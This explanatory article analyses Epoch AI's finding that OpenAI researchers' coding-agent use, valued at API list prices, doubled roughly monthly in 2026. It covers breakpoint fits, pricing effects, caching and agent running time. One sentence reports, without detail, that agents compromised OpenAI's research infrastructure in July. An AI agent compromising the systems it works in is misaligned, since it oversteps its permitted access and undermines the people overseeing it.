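# Epoch AI's finding that coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers doubles roughly every month

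## What did Epoch AI find, and where do the figures come from?

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Coding agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step computer work, such as writing, running and testing code, with little step-by-step direction. OpenAI sells one called Codex, and its own researchers use agents throughout the working day. Use is measured in dollars per researcher per day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 6 September on how agents were changing the company's research. They run from the start of 2026 to August, and by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day.

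Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson published the finding on 5 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short pieces on single trends in AI. Epoch keeps public datasets on AI models, data centres and chip sales, and tests what AI models can do. The OpenAI piece, like much of Epoch's work, is secondary analysis, in which staff look for patterns in numbers that somebody else has collected. That autumn, for instance, they also compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for signs of chip smuggling. In another entry in the series, Epoch puts the doubling time of new AI computing capacity worldwide at nine months. A quantity that doubled every month would grow 512-fold in that time. Edelman and Emberson did not claim that the monthly doubling had lasted that long, and their summary says only that it was happening "recently".

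Epoch originally titled the piece *Coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers is doubling roughly every month*. By 11 November the title was *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, although "spending" remained in the web address and, as late as 24 November, in Epoch's own list. The one-sentence summary, that use "has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to breakpoint fits", did not change, so Epoch kept both the rate and the kind of fit. Epoch could have added data without changing the summary, but OpenAI's next report on the subject cannot have been the reason for the new title, because it came out on 18 November, a week after that title was in place.

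A likelier reason is that "spending" was the wrong word. OpenAI's researchers do not pay for their agents, and the dollar figures are list prices, which differ from what the use costs the company. The confusion was common. On 8 October, Stewart (2026) described the piece in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, as being about OpenAI's "soaring internal spending". A month earlier, ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* said that researchers "spend" around $600 a day. OpenAI was more careful and wrote of researchers "using" inference (running a finished model) "at API prices".

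### From a request to a dollar figure

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex usage data by Johnston, Holtz and other OpenAI staff and academics, describes agentic tools as systems that users can give a task of several steps. The system uses other software, inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes files without waiting for further instructions, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one.

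Suppose a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, has crashed overnight. A researcher asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent's model responds with a command, perhaps one that opens the log file. A program wrapped around the model runs the command and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model processes the whole text again and produces another command, such as a search of the code for the function named in the error message. Then it edits a file and runs a test. If the test fails, the program adds the new error message to the text and the loop continues. The session ends when the model writes a summary for the researcher, who may accept the fix or send it back. Sessions can last minutes or hours. A researcher can have several going at once, and an agent can start subagents to handle parts of the job.

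Models process text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Input tokens are those that go into the model, and output tokens are those it produces. The count climbs quickly because an agent's accumulated record goes back into the model at every step. An agent may process millions of tokens to change ten lines of code.

Outside developers who connect their software to OpenAI's models through its application programming interface, or API, pay by the token. OpenAI publishes a price per million tokens for each model, higher for output than for input. Multiplying a session's tokens by those prices gives its value in dollars. Suppose the prices were $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with no discounts. A session that takes in 20 million tokens and produces half a million would come to $45. Thirteen such sessions in a day would come to $585, close to OpenAI's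 figure for its median researcher in August.

Anyone with a subscription can do the same calculation. The software developer Simon Willison did it for his own agents in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. He pays OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival company, $100 a month each, and he ran a small tool on his laptop to estimate what the same use would have cost at per-token prices. The result measures how much he used the agents rather than what he paid, and OpenAI's figures for its researchers are estimates of the same sort.

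### The typical researcher and the heavy user

According to figures OpenAI published for mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day. The researcher at the 90th percentile, whose use exceeded that of nine in ten colleagues, was using more than $7,000 a day.

The second figure is nearly twelve times the first, which is a good reason to report both rather than an average that mixes the two groups together. The published figures give a lower bound for that average. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 each a day, they contribute at least $700 to it. The next four-tenths, who use at least $600 each, contribute at least another $240. Even if the bottom half used nothing, the average would be at least $940 a day, over 50% more than the median researcher uses. The true average is probably a good deal higher, since some people in the top tenth must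 use far more than $7,000.

Neither figure reveals OpenAI's total. Multiplying $600 by the number of researchers would give too low an answer, and OpenAI did not publish the average in dollars that would give the right one. The two figures can also grow at different speeds, and have since done so. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November, the October median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile $23,000, after a month in which the 90th percentile grew faster. The median researcher can also be a different person from one month to the next. A rising median means that agent use has spread through the middle of the organisation, because a few enthusiasts could not raise the median by themselves.

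Most of the rise to $600 came late. OpenAI wrote that at the start of the year its median researcher used agents "only in modest amounts", and published a chart of the months that followed. Willison (2026) described the line as near zero in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June. It then stayed almost flat into July before climbing steeply to roughly $600 in August. The investor Tom Tunguz put the late-March value at $14. The two readings do not match well, but both concern the bottom of an axis that runs to $700, where a small reading error can change the value severalfold. Any estimate of total growth since the spring is therefore uncertain too. The steep part of the line is much easier to read. The uneven growth is a reason to use a breakpoint fit, a trend line that may change slope at a date chosen from the data.

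### OpenAI's September report

OpenAI said it published the data because the public needs to know how the most capable AI systems develop inside the companies that build them, and how far those systems are already driving research there. It was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI systems. OpenAI said that it and other companies should be obliged to track their progress towards this publicly, and that it would keep reporting even if they were not. It also hoped to encourage other companies to disclose such data and to help the field agree on how to measure it.

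OpenAI also benefits from reporting heavy use of coding agents, because it sells Codex and use by its own experts is good advertising. In the same report, it announced that it had met a goal set the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and fast-rising agent use is consistent with that claim. But OpenAI cautioned that its measurements were preliminary and that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with metrics like these, because research has many bottlenecks. The report also covers matters that are awkward for OpenAI and that a plain sales document would have left out, including the discovery in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

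Data of this sort were scarce. Fortune (2026) called the report an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading AI developer, and noted that it carried the company's name but no individual author's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam considered its month-by-month record of the tasks agents completed the first such detailed data from inside an AI company. Google later released a similar chart for a single period. Outside researchers have had to gather their own data. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues found no public dataset of everyday coding-agent use that covered several agents and model families, so they collected roughly 4,300 sessions themselves. Those sessions are enough to study what happens within a session, but not how much the staff of one company use agents or how fast their use is growing.

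Two of OpenAI's definitions affect how to read the dollar figures. The first is "researcher", which in the report means any member of the research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. It is hard to guess whether the median for only the scientists who design experiments would be higher or lower, because a manager may hardly use an agent, while an infrastructure engineer may have several running all day.

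The second is coverage. OpenAI wrote that its metrics capture "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the tools change so quickly. The missing use makes the dollar level too low, but it distorts the growth rate only if the missing share changed over time, for instance because OpenAI began to log a tool that researchers had been using for months. If "most" means more than half, and held throughout the year, better logging could account for at most one of the apparent doublings. On Willison's reading of the chart, the median doubled three or four times between April and August, so most of the rise would remain. The recent monthly rate is more sensitive to logging changes, because the median doubled only twice from June to August. A sudden improvement in logging during those weeks could make growth look faster than it was, though it would have to be large and abrupt to make slow growth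 look like a monthly doubling.

OpenAI and Epoch are therefore each responsible for part of the finding. OpenAI recorded its staff's use, decided whom to count as a researcher, converted the use into dollars and published the results for the median and the 90th percentile. Epoch fitted trend lines to those results and calculated the doubling time from them. OpenAI also used a classification of AI research work that Epoch had developed to sort its agents' tokens by type of task, but the dollar figures do not depend on that classification. Anyone who doubts Epoch's trend lines can read the values off OpenAI's chart and fit their own. But an error in OpenAI's logs would carry through to the doubling time, and fitting a different trend line would not reveal it.

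## How was the doubling time estimated, and has the trend held?

Calculating a doubling time assumes exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage in each equal period. At 50% a month, $100 of daily agent use becomes $150 after one month, $225 after two and about $338 after three. On an ordinary chart, the line curves upwards and seems to take off at some point, even though the growth rate is constant. The apparent take-off point depends mostly on the scale of the axis.

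A logarithmic axis removes this illusion, because equal distances on it stand for equal multiples. The step from $150 to $300 is as tall as the step from $1,200 to $2,400, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. If U(t) is daily use in dollars and t is time in months, the line is

ln U(t) = a + bt

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the starting level and b is the slope. Use has doubled once ln U has risen by ln 2, which is about 0.693, so

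doubling time = ln 2 ÷ b

A slope of 0.693 (ln 2) a month means use doubles every month. If use grows 50% a month, the slope is ln 1.5, or 0.405, and the doubling time is 1.7 months.

With two measurements, the slope is the logarithm of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, divided by the number of months between them. With more measurements, the usual method is least squares, which picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. On a logarithmic axis those distances represent ratios, so a value 20% below the line counts the same at $50 as at $5,000.

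This is a problem when the values are tiny. Zero has no logarithm, and a rise from $0.50 to $5 counts as much as a rise from $600 to $6,000. OpenAI's median was close to zero until February, so anyone fitting a line to it has to decide where to start. Misreading the chart by $7 changes a value of $600 by about 1% but a value of $14 by half.

### Putting a break in the line

If growth speeds up partway through, a single straight line describes it badly. A breakpoint fit joins two straight lines end to end, at whatever date suits the data best:

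ln U(t) = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − c)

The break occurs at date c. Before c, the last term is zero and the slope is b₁. After c, the last term adds the difference between the slopes, so the line continues from the same height with slope b₂. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ b₁ before the break and ln 2 ÷ b₂ after it. A statement about recent growth, such as Epoch's, comes from b₂.

A computer can find the break, c, by trying a range of dates. For each date, it fits the slopes by least squares and records the sum of the squared errors. The estimate of c is the date with the smallest sum.

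A line with a break always fits at least as well as a line without one, because it can become the straight line by making b₁ and b₂ equal. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra freedom. One common way is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used to choose between a straight line and a line with one break. For fits like these, BIC comes to

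BIC = n ln(S ÷ n) + k ln n

where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of values that the fit has to estimate. Lower is better. A straight line has two such values, a and b. A line with a break has four, because it adds another slope and a date. The break therefore has to improve the fit by enough to make up for an extra 2 ln n.

How much the break must reduce the squared errors depends heavily on n, the number of data points. The required reduction is about 41% with eight monthly points, but only 5% with 230 daily points, roughly the number of days from the start of January to mid-August.

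That lower bar would be reasonable if the 230 points were independent, but daily figures for one company's staff are not. Mostly the same people work on the same projects from one day to the next, and a new model or security rule can change everyone's use at once, affecting every later point. So the 230 daily points may hold little more information than a few dozen independent ones, and a 5% improvement could easily be chance.

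Smoothing makes the overlap worse. In a 28-day trailing average, for instance, neighbouring points share 27 of their 28 days. Averaging does not change the measured rate of steady exponential growth, because it multiplies every value by the same constant. But it spreads a sudden change over four weeks, which can shift the date when the change appears to happen.

### One summer, several growth rates

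Breakpoint fits to the median and the 90th percentile would each have their own break date and doubling times before and after it, but Edelman and Emberson gave a single rounded rate in their summary.

In the median series, the result can depend heavily on the break. Willison read the median as about $50 in April and $150 in June, and the Ukrainian site Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* gave $162 for July. By mid-August it was above $600. If each value is placed at the middle of its month and August is taken as $600, the best straight line through the natural logs of all four has a slope of 0.57 a month, or a doubling every 1.2 months. The line fits April and June well, but it gives $251 for July, when the actual figure was $162, and $443 for August, when it was above $600.

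The estimated doubling time is much shorter if the line has a break in July. The rise from $162 to $600 is 3.7-fold, and the natural logarithm of 3.7 is 1.31. If that rise took one month, the doubling time was 0.693 ÷ 1.31, or 0.53 months, which is about 16 days. Without the break, the same four values can give a doubling time of five weeks.

These values don't determine the date of the break either. The best line through April, June and July alone doubles every 1.7 months. To reach $600 in mid-August, the second part of the line has to double every 18 days if the break comes in mid-July, or every 11 days if it comes at the end of July. Both versions fit equally well, because only one point lies after the break and the second part can always be made steep enough to reach it. The full chart has more points in that stretch, but the climb had lasted only a few weeks by mid-August, so a later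 break with a steeper slope would still be hard to tell apart from an earlier break with a gentler one.

Growth in the spring is also uncertain, because the estimate depends on which starting value is used. Willison's values for April and June imply a doubling every 38 days. Tunguz's $14 for late March and the same June value imply a doubling every 24 days, which would be faster than Epoch's recent rate.

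Epoch's monthly rate is much closer to the average pace since spring than to the pace of the August climb. This suggests that its fits don't just reflect the last few weeks of the chart, but confirming that would require the break dates. Token counts also grew at a similar pace before the summer climb began. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher's monthly output tokens rose more than fiftyfold between November 2025 and June 2026, an average doubling time of at most five and a half weeks.

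### How far to trust a break

The median barely moved from June to July and then almost quadrupled, a pattern that reflects some mixture of new models, new tools and security restrictions. A trend line with a single break fits this pattern poorly because it can change slope only once, so it cannot rise, level off and rise again. The plateau has to be counted with either the earlier or the later growth, and growth in whichever period includes it looks slower than it was.

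Another possibility is that use jumped to a new level without any lasting change in its growth rate. A model of this would allow the second part of the line to start higher than the first part ended. If use did jump once but the fitted line has to be continuous, the jump inflates b₂ and makes the estimated doubling time too short. In August, while use was still climbing, nobody outside OpenAI could have told a jump from a faster trend by looking at the chart.

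Choosing the date of the break after seeing the data adds another bias. Random variation makes almost any series bend somewhere, and searching every possible date finds the largest bend. An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the date in advance, so it overstates the certainty of the break. The decision to study a series can have the same effect, because people are more likely to write about a series that has just risen sharply, and such a series is more likely than most to slow down next.

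Epoch's staff addressed some of these problems in their April report on AI capabilities. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress, including a straight line, a line with one optional break, and several curves that steepen gradually. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions against the later data, and then left out observations to see whether a different curve came out best. For daily series they left out blocks of a tenth of the data at a time, which is sensible because removing a single day from a smooth series changes almost nothing. A tenth of OpenAI's January-to-August chart is a little over three weeks, and leaving out the last three weeks would remove much of the August climb.

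Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for earlier models. But several gradually steepening curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend harder to detect. OpenAI's chart covered an even shorter period, less than eight months.

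Break dates can be less certain still, even when it is fairly clear that growth sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Refitting a line with one break to METR's data thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points, clearly favours a break. Half of the resulting dates fall between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty falls at the start of 2023 or earlier.

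### September and October

OpenAI's November update is a better test than any of these checks because it came six weeks after Epoch's finding, so its figures could not have influenced the choice of break.

OpenAI reported that the median rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400 a day, and the 90th percentile rose 105%, to $23,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gave the September values as $1,500 and $11,000. Those rounded amounts imply growth of 60% and 109%, and rounding could explain the difference from OpenAI's percentages.

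Median use grew 62% in one month, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ ln 1.62 = 1.44 months, or about 44 days. Use at the 90th percentile grew by a factor of 2.05, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ ln 2.05 = 0.97 months, or about 29 days. Over that month, heavy use grew at about Epoch's rate, while typical use grew more slowly.

Since August, however, the median has risen fourfold, from just over $600 to $2,400. If each figure represents the middle of its month, the median doubled twice in two months, which matches Epoch's rate. The 90th percentile rose 3.3-fold, from just over $7,000 to $23,000, doubling every 1.2 months. These rates are approximate. If the August median was $650, its doubling time would be 1.06 months. If it was $600 but the October figure described the end of the month, the doubling time would be 1.25 months.

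The choice of starting month matters more than either of those details:

| Start | Median use per day | Growth to October | Months | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | about $50 | 48-fold | 6 | 1.1 |
| June | about $150 | 16-fold | 4 | 1.0 |
| July | $162 | 15-fold | 3 | 0.8 |
| Mid-August | over $600 | 4-fold | 2 | 1.0 |
| September | $1,500 | 1.6-fold | 1 | 1.4 |

The median doubled four times in the four months from June to October. It hardly grew in the first month, but faster growth from July onward roughly made up for that. Only the estimate that starts in July, which covers all of the faster growth and leaves out the flat month, gives a doubling time much shorter than a month.

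The October median was $2,400, which fits monthly doubling from $600 in August better than the other explanations that were open then. The median would have stayed near $600 if the earlier climb had been a one-off jump followed by another plateau, and it would have passed $8,000 if the pace from July to August had continued. Monthly doubling was slightly less accurate at the 90th percentile, where it predicted a rise from $7,000 to $28,000 and the actual figure was $23,000.

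Epoch's rate held up well for the two months after its data ended, but growth slowed each month. The median rose 3.7-fold from July to August, 2.5-fold from August to September and 1.6-fold from September to October. The last two increases average out to monthly doubling, but the overall pattern is what a burst of adoption would look like as it wore off. If the slowdown continued, the doubling time would soon be well over a month.

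However, there are only three growth figures, and a small error in either month's value has a large effect over so short a period. If holidays, deadlines or gaps in the logs typically shifted each monthly median by 10%, the doubling time between September and October could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.0 months. From August to October, the same errors would give a range of about 0.9 to 1.1 months. The two-month rate is therefore the better estimate of the recent trend, and the one-month rate is an early sign of a slowdown that November's figures could confirm or reverse.

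### The gap between typical and heavy users

OpenAI wrote of its October figures that the heaviest users "are pulling further ahead". That was true from September to October, when the 90th percentile rose from 7.3 to 9.6 times the median and the gap between them more than doubled, from $9,500 to $20,600 a day.

In OpenAI's figures for mid-August, though, the 90th percentile of use was nearly twelve times the median. Over the next month the median grew 2.5-fold and the 90th percentile grew 57%, so the ratio fell sharply before it began to rise again. The typical researcher was closer to the heavy users in relative terms in October than in August, but the gap in dollars widened throughout.

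The dollar gap is more useful for estimating computing demand, because an extra $20,000 of daily use takes the same capacity whatever the median is. The ratio better shows whether heavy users' usage is growing faster than the median. If both series kept growing as they did from September to October, the ratio would rise by about 27% a month and double in about three months. But it had fallen by 37% the month before, so it is too early to treat the increase as a trend.

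## What does a dollar of use at API prices measure?

A dollar of agent use stands for a fixed amount of computing only while prices, and the mix of models that researchers choose, stay the same. For one researcher on one day, the dollar figure is

D = Σₘ Σₖ qₘₖ × pₘₖ

Here m runs over the models the researcher used, k runs over the kinds of token, q is the number of tokens in millions, and p is the list price per million. The main kinds are new input, cached input (text the model has recently processed) and output. OpenAI lists o3-mini, an older model, at $1.10 per million tokens for new input, $0.55 for cached input and $4.40 for output.

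The dollar total is the number of tokens times the average price per token, so its growth rate on a logarithmic scale is the sum of their growth rates. If dollars doubled every month while the average price rose 20% a month, tokens would double every 1.4 months. Epoch's doubling time is for dollars, and it could be shorter or longer than the doubling time for tokens.

### Dearer tokens and repeated tokens

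Choosing a more expensive model raises the dollar figure even if the researcher gets no more done. According to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (2026), GPT-5.6 Cyber cost $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, 3.1 and 3.75 times the promotional rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model of the same generation. The more expensive model isn't always much better at the task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's results on one coding benchmark, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

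OpenAI's business customers have been moving towards larger models. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, OpenAI's study of their requests from 20 April to 22 November, reports that weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for large reasoning models and 1.4-fold overall. The large models' share of requests therefore rose 2.5-fold. If a request to a large model cost five times as much as any other, and the share went from 10% to 25%, the average price per request would rise 43% in seven months. Anything that doubled monthly would grow 128-fold in that time. A gradual shift like this adds little to sustained growth, but if everybody switched at once, the total could rise fivefold, which would look like a break in the trend on a chart.

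Long sessions raise the total in a less obvious way. Because the agent's whole record goes back into the model each time, a session in which each step adds s tokens takes in, over n steps,

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

input tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step, 50 steps take in 2.6 million tokens and 200 steps take in 40.2 million. An agent that wanders for 200 steps before it fixes a bug therefore uses almost 16 times as much input as one that fixes the same bug in 50. In practice the software around the model usually shortens the record when it gets too long, which limits the effect.

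Caching limits it too. In a 100-step session of this kind, 98% of the input is text that the model has processed before. The provider can store the results of that processing and reuse them, at a lower price, if the next request begins with exactly the same text. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, which draws on a price index covering 44 vendors, reports that caching saved 66% on average where vendors offered it.

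The $45 session in the earlier example would cost $19 if 98% of its input came from a cache at a 66% discount, and less than $10 at a 90% discount. OpenAI did not say in its September report whether its dollar figures include such discounts. If they don't, the figures could be several times too high, but their growth rate would be about right as long as the cached share of input stayed steady.

List prices also fall. In November, OpenAI set GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, IBTimes UK reported. If researchers moved all their work to the new model and doubled their tokens in the same month, their dollar figure would rise only 60%. The dollar figure could understate growth in finished work even more, because OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a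 third of the cost. Anyone who uses the November figures to check whether growth has slowed will have to allow for the cheaper model.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, over a longer period, the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models. If the dollar value of use doubles every month while prices fall at that rate, the amount of work of a fixed quality that those dollars can buy doubles about every 0.8 months. This estimate is generous because it values all use by the standard of older models, and OpenAI's researchers may be using most of the money to get better answers from newer ones.

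### Models without a public price

OpenAI's researchers can use models before release, when they have no list price. Willison guessed that the late-July jump in the median came from staff getting access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced that model on 3 September, so it had no public price during the August climb.

In its September report, OpenAI does not explain how it values the use of unreleased models. It published the report three days after announcing Astra, so it could have applied Astra's launch price to earlier use of the model. It could also have used the price of the closest released model, or left that use out.

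The choice matters most around a launch. If OpenAI valued Astra's tokens at an older model's lower price in August and at Astra's own price from September, the dollar figures would have jumped without any change in what researchers did. Leaving unreleased models out of the count would have a similar effect, because existing use would first appear in the data on launch day. The median rose 2.5-fold from August to September, faster than Epoch's monthly doubling, and some of that rise could come from a change in how Astra's use was counted. If OpenAI applied Astra's launch price throughout, the figures don't have this distortion.

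### A bill for $1.3 million

Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, posted a bill that shows how much price alone can change a total. The bill was $1,305,088.81 for 30 days of API use, mostly of GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes about 100 copies of Codex that reviewed code changes, searched for security holes and wrote fixes for Steinberger's three-person team. The copies used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. OpenAI covered the bill and treats it as an investment in research.

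The average price was $2.16 per million tokens. A typical request involved about 79,000 tokens and cost 17 cents. Most of the money went on Codex's Fast Mode, which responds faster at a much higher price. Steinberger said that without it the bill would have been about $300,000, or $0.50 per million tokens. That is a cut of 77%, although The Next Web put it at 70%. The same tokens could therefore count as $1.3 million of use or about $300,000, depending on how quickly the team wanted responses.

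Split among three people, the bill was $14,500 per person per day, about twice the daily use of OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher in August. At the standard rate, it would have been $3,300 per person, less than half of that researcher's use.

A price as low as $0.50 per million tokens suggests that most of the tokens were cached input. The rates eesel AI gives imply an input price of $4 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.5 cost about the same, at most one token in eight can have been new input or output.

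Market prices were also falling. Steinberger's $2.16 was close to the June average of just over $2 that ITPro reported from an index of what customers pay for tokens. By 5 September the index was at $0.99. At average prices, a customer's bill for the same number of tokens would have halved in about three months.

Fast Mode's higher prices could account for the steepest part of OpenAI's chart. If the median researcher had switched everything to Fast Mode in late July, the same token use would have gone from $162 to about $700 a day, more than the actual rise to August. OpenAI did not report such a switch, but it also did not split its September figures by speed of service, so the dollar series alone cannot rule one out.

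### List price and cost

Mink pointed out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI has not disclosed what the agents' work costs it. An API price normally has to cover the chips, electricity and staff needed to run the agents and also contribute to research, training and profit, so the running cost is probably well below the published dollar figures.

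Cost and price can also change separately. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* includes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to improve its serving software and cut the cost of serving models by 20%. That saving doesn't change the dollar value of a session unless OpenAI also lowers its prices. Monitoring, on the other hand, adds to costs. According to Mink, OpenAI estimated that it requires roughly 20% on top of the computing being monitored, with large differences between workloads. The list price of an agent's tokens may not include that overhead.

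The list price can be the right measure of cost if cost means the revenue OpenAI gives up. Chips that run a researcher's agents cannot serve a paying customer at the same time. If OpenAI is short of capacity and could have sold it at full price, it loses roughly the list value. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, it loses almost nothing. The cost therefore depends on how busy OpenAI's data centres are, and may vary with the time of day.

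List prices are still useful for weighting tokens. A plain count treats a cached input token from a small model the same as an output token from the largest one, even though the output token takes far more computation. Weighting by price corrects for much of this difference. In the index of 44 vendors, output tokens cost 3.74 times as much as input tokens on average.

They also give outsiders a sense of scale. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, calculated that the 90th-percentile researcher's $7,000 a day comes to about $2.5 million a year. At October's $23,000 a day, it would be $8.4 million. A university laboratory would pay that much for each such researcher to run the same tokens through OpenAI's API, less any discount it could negotiate. But Mink cautioned that OpenAI's figures do not establish the budget another organisation would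 need. A cheaper model or a more careful user could get similar work done for less.

### Output tokens and running time

Price changes do not directly affect a count of output tokens. Johnston and colleagues found that this count rose more than fiftyfold between November 2025 and June 2026, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) gives the rise as 56-fold among active users in research. The count combines Codex and ChatGPT. Until August 2025, the average OpenAI employee used ChatGPT for more than 90% of tokens, so the November base probably includes substantial chatbot use. If so, agent use alone grew more than 56-fold.

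By August the rise had reached 124-fold, but its starting date is uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* counted it from December, whereas OpenAI's June figure started in November. This makes little difference to the long-run rate, which is a doubling every 1.15 months from December or every 1.3 months from November.

The starting month matters much more for the summer. Median dollars rose about fourfold between June and mid-August. If both token figures start in November, median output tokens rose only 2.2-fold over those months, so dollars per output token rose by about 80%. More expensive models, faster service or longer input could explain that. If the 124-fold rise instead started in December, and tokens grew at their average pace from November to December, then they rose 3.9-fold over the summer, and nearly all the growth in dollars came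 from greater token use. The reported date supports a December start, but a news report could easily be a month out. The medians for dollars and tokens may also belong to different people, so any split between price and quantity is approximate.

OpenAI's other measure is running time. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, and agents running at the same time are counted separately. Before June, OpenAI's research organisation had less agent running time than human working time. By mid-August it had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Running time doubled every 1.5 months if the two were equal at the beginning of June, or every 0.9 months if they were equal only at the end of June.

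OpenAI reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day for October, 11 times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Over those five months, the figure doubled every 1.4 months on average.

OpenAI divided the August figure for running time, 3.1, by human workdays, but divided the October figure, 5.7, by calendar days, which include weekends. At 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, a researcher's agents run for about 40 agent-workdays a week, or 8.0 per human workday if the researcher works five eight-hour days. Growth from 3.1 to 8.0 is 2.6-fold in two months, a doubling every 1.5 months, which agrees well with the rate since May. Without the conversion, growth would appear to be 84%, a doubling every 2.3 months. Longer working weeks would lower the converted October figure, to 6.4 for someone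 who works 50 hours.

For May, the same conversion gives an eleventh of 5.7, or about 0.5 agent-workdays per calendar day, which is 0.7 per human workday. This fits OpenAI's statement that before June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Months | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median output tokens | November–June | 56-fold | 7 | 1.2 |
| Median output tokens, if counted from December | December–August | 124-fold | 8 | 1.15 |
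| Median output tokens, if counted from November | November–August | 124-fold | 9 | 1.3 |
| Running time per researcher | May–October | 11-fold | 5 | 1.4 |
| Median dollars | April–October | 48-fold | 6 | 1.1 |

Price changes cannot be the main reason for the growth in dollars, since tokens and running time also grew more than tenfold. Over the summer, running time rose from less than human working time to about three times human working time, which is also evidence against the idea that Fast Mode produced the August climb. Fast Mode shortens the time an agent needs for the same work, so a switch to it would have raised dollars while lowering hours.

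The dollar value of use grew faster than running time. At its April-to-October pace, the median dollar value would have risen about 25-fold in five months, compared with 11-fold for average running time. Part of the gap may be due to each hour becoming more expensive. Another part may come from comparing a median with an average, because the median can rise much faster when agents spread from a few enthusiasts to everyone else.

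At API prices, an hour of agent time at OpenAI cost at least $71 in October, or $51 if the dollar figures are per working day. This is the lower bound on average daily use, which was $940 for August and comes to $3,260 for October, divided by the agents' running time. Steinberger's 100 agents, if they ran around the clock, averaged $18 an hour in Fast Mode and would have averaged about $4 without it. OpenAI's higher figure could be due to larger models or to agents that process more text per hour. Running time alone can't show which, because an hour on a small model counts the same as an hour on the largest. As Mink noted, it also doesn't measure how much useful research the agents produce.

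## Why did researchers' use of agents rise so fast in 2026?

The average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for about four hours a day in May and about 46 hours a day in October, an elevenfold rise. If every researcher had kept one agent running 24 hours a day, the total would have risen only sixfold, so the rest of the increase must have come from agents working in parallel.

OpenAI has documented that parallel work is spreading and that researchers are handing over more kinds of work. It has not explained the timing, in particular why the median began to climb so steeply in late July, so outsiders have had to guess.

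### Many agents per researcher

Running several agents at once was already normal at OpenAI by June. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who runs a website about Codex, quotes figures from Johnston and colleagues for the week ending 11 June. Only 10.7% of OpenAI's staff ran one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. At the 99th percentile, a staff member's agents ran for a total of 71 hours a day, up 88% since 7 April. By October, the average researcher's agents ran for almost two-thirds as long. The comparison is loose because the June figures cover all staff, but use close to that of the top 1% seems to have become ordinary among researchers within four months.

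In August, about 70% of researchers ran four or more agents at once at some point in the day. The share was still above two-thirds in mid-October, when more than 10% ran sixteen or more, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Over the same two months, median use in dollars quadrupled and running time per researcher more than doubled. So most of the growth since August has probably come from people who already ran several agents at once, rather than from people who had just started doing so.

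OpenAI counts the most agents each researcher has running at once during a day, including subagents. A researcher who gives one job to one agent therefore reaches four if that agent starts three subagents, even for a couple of minutes.

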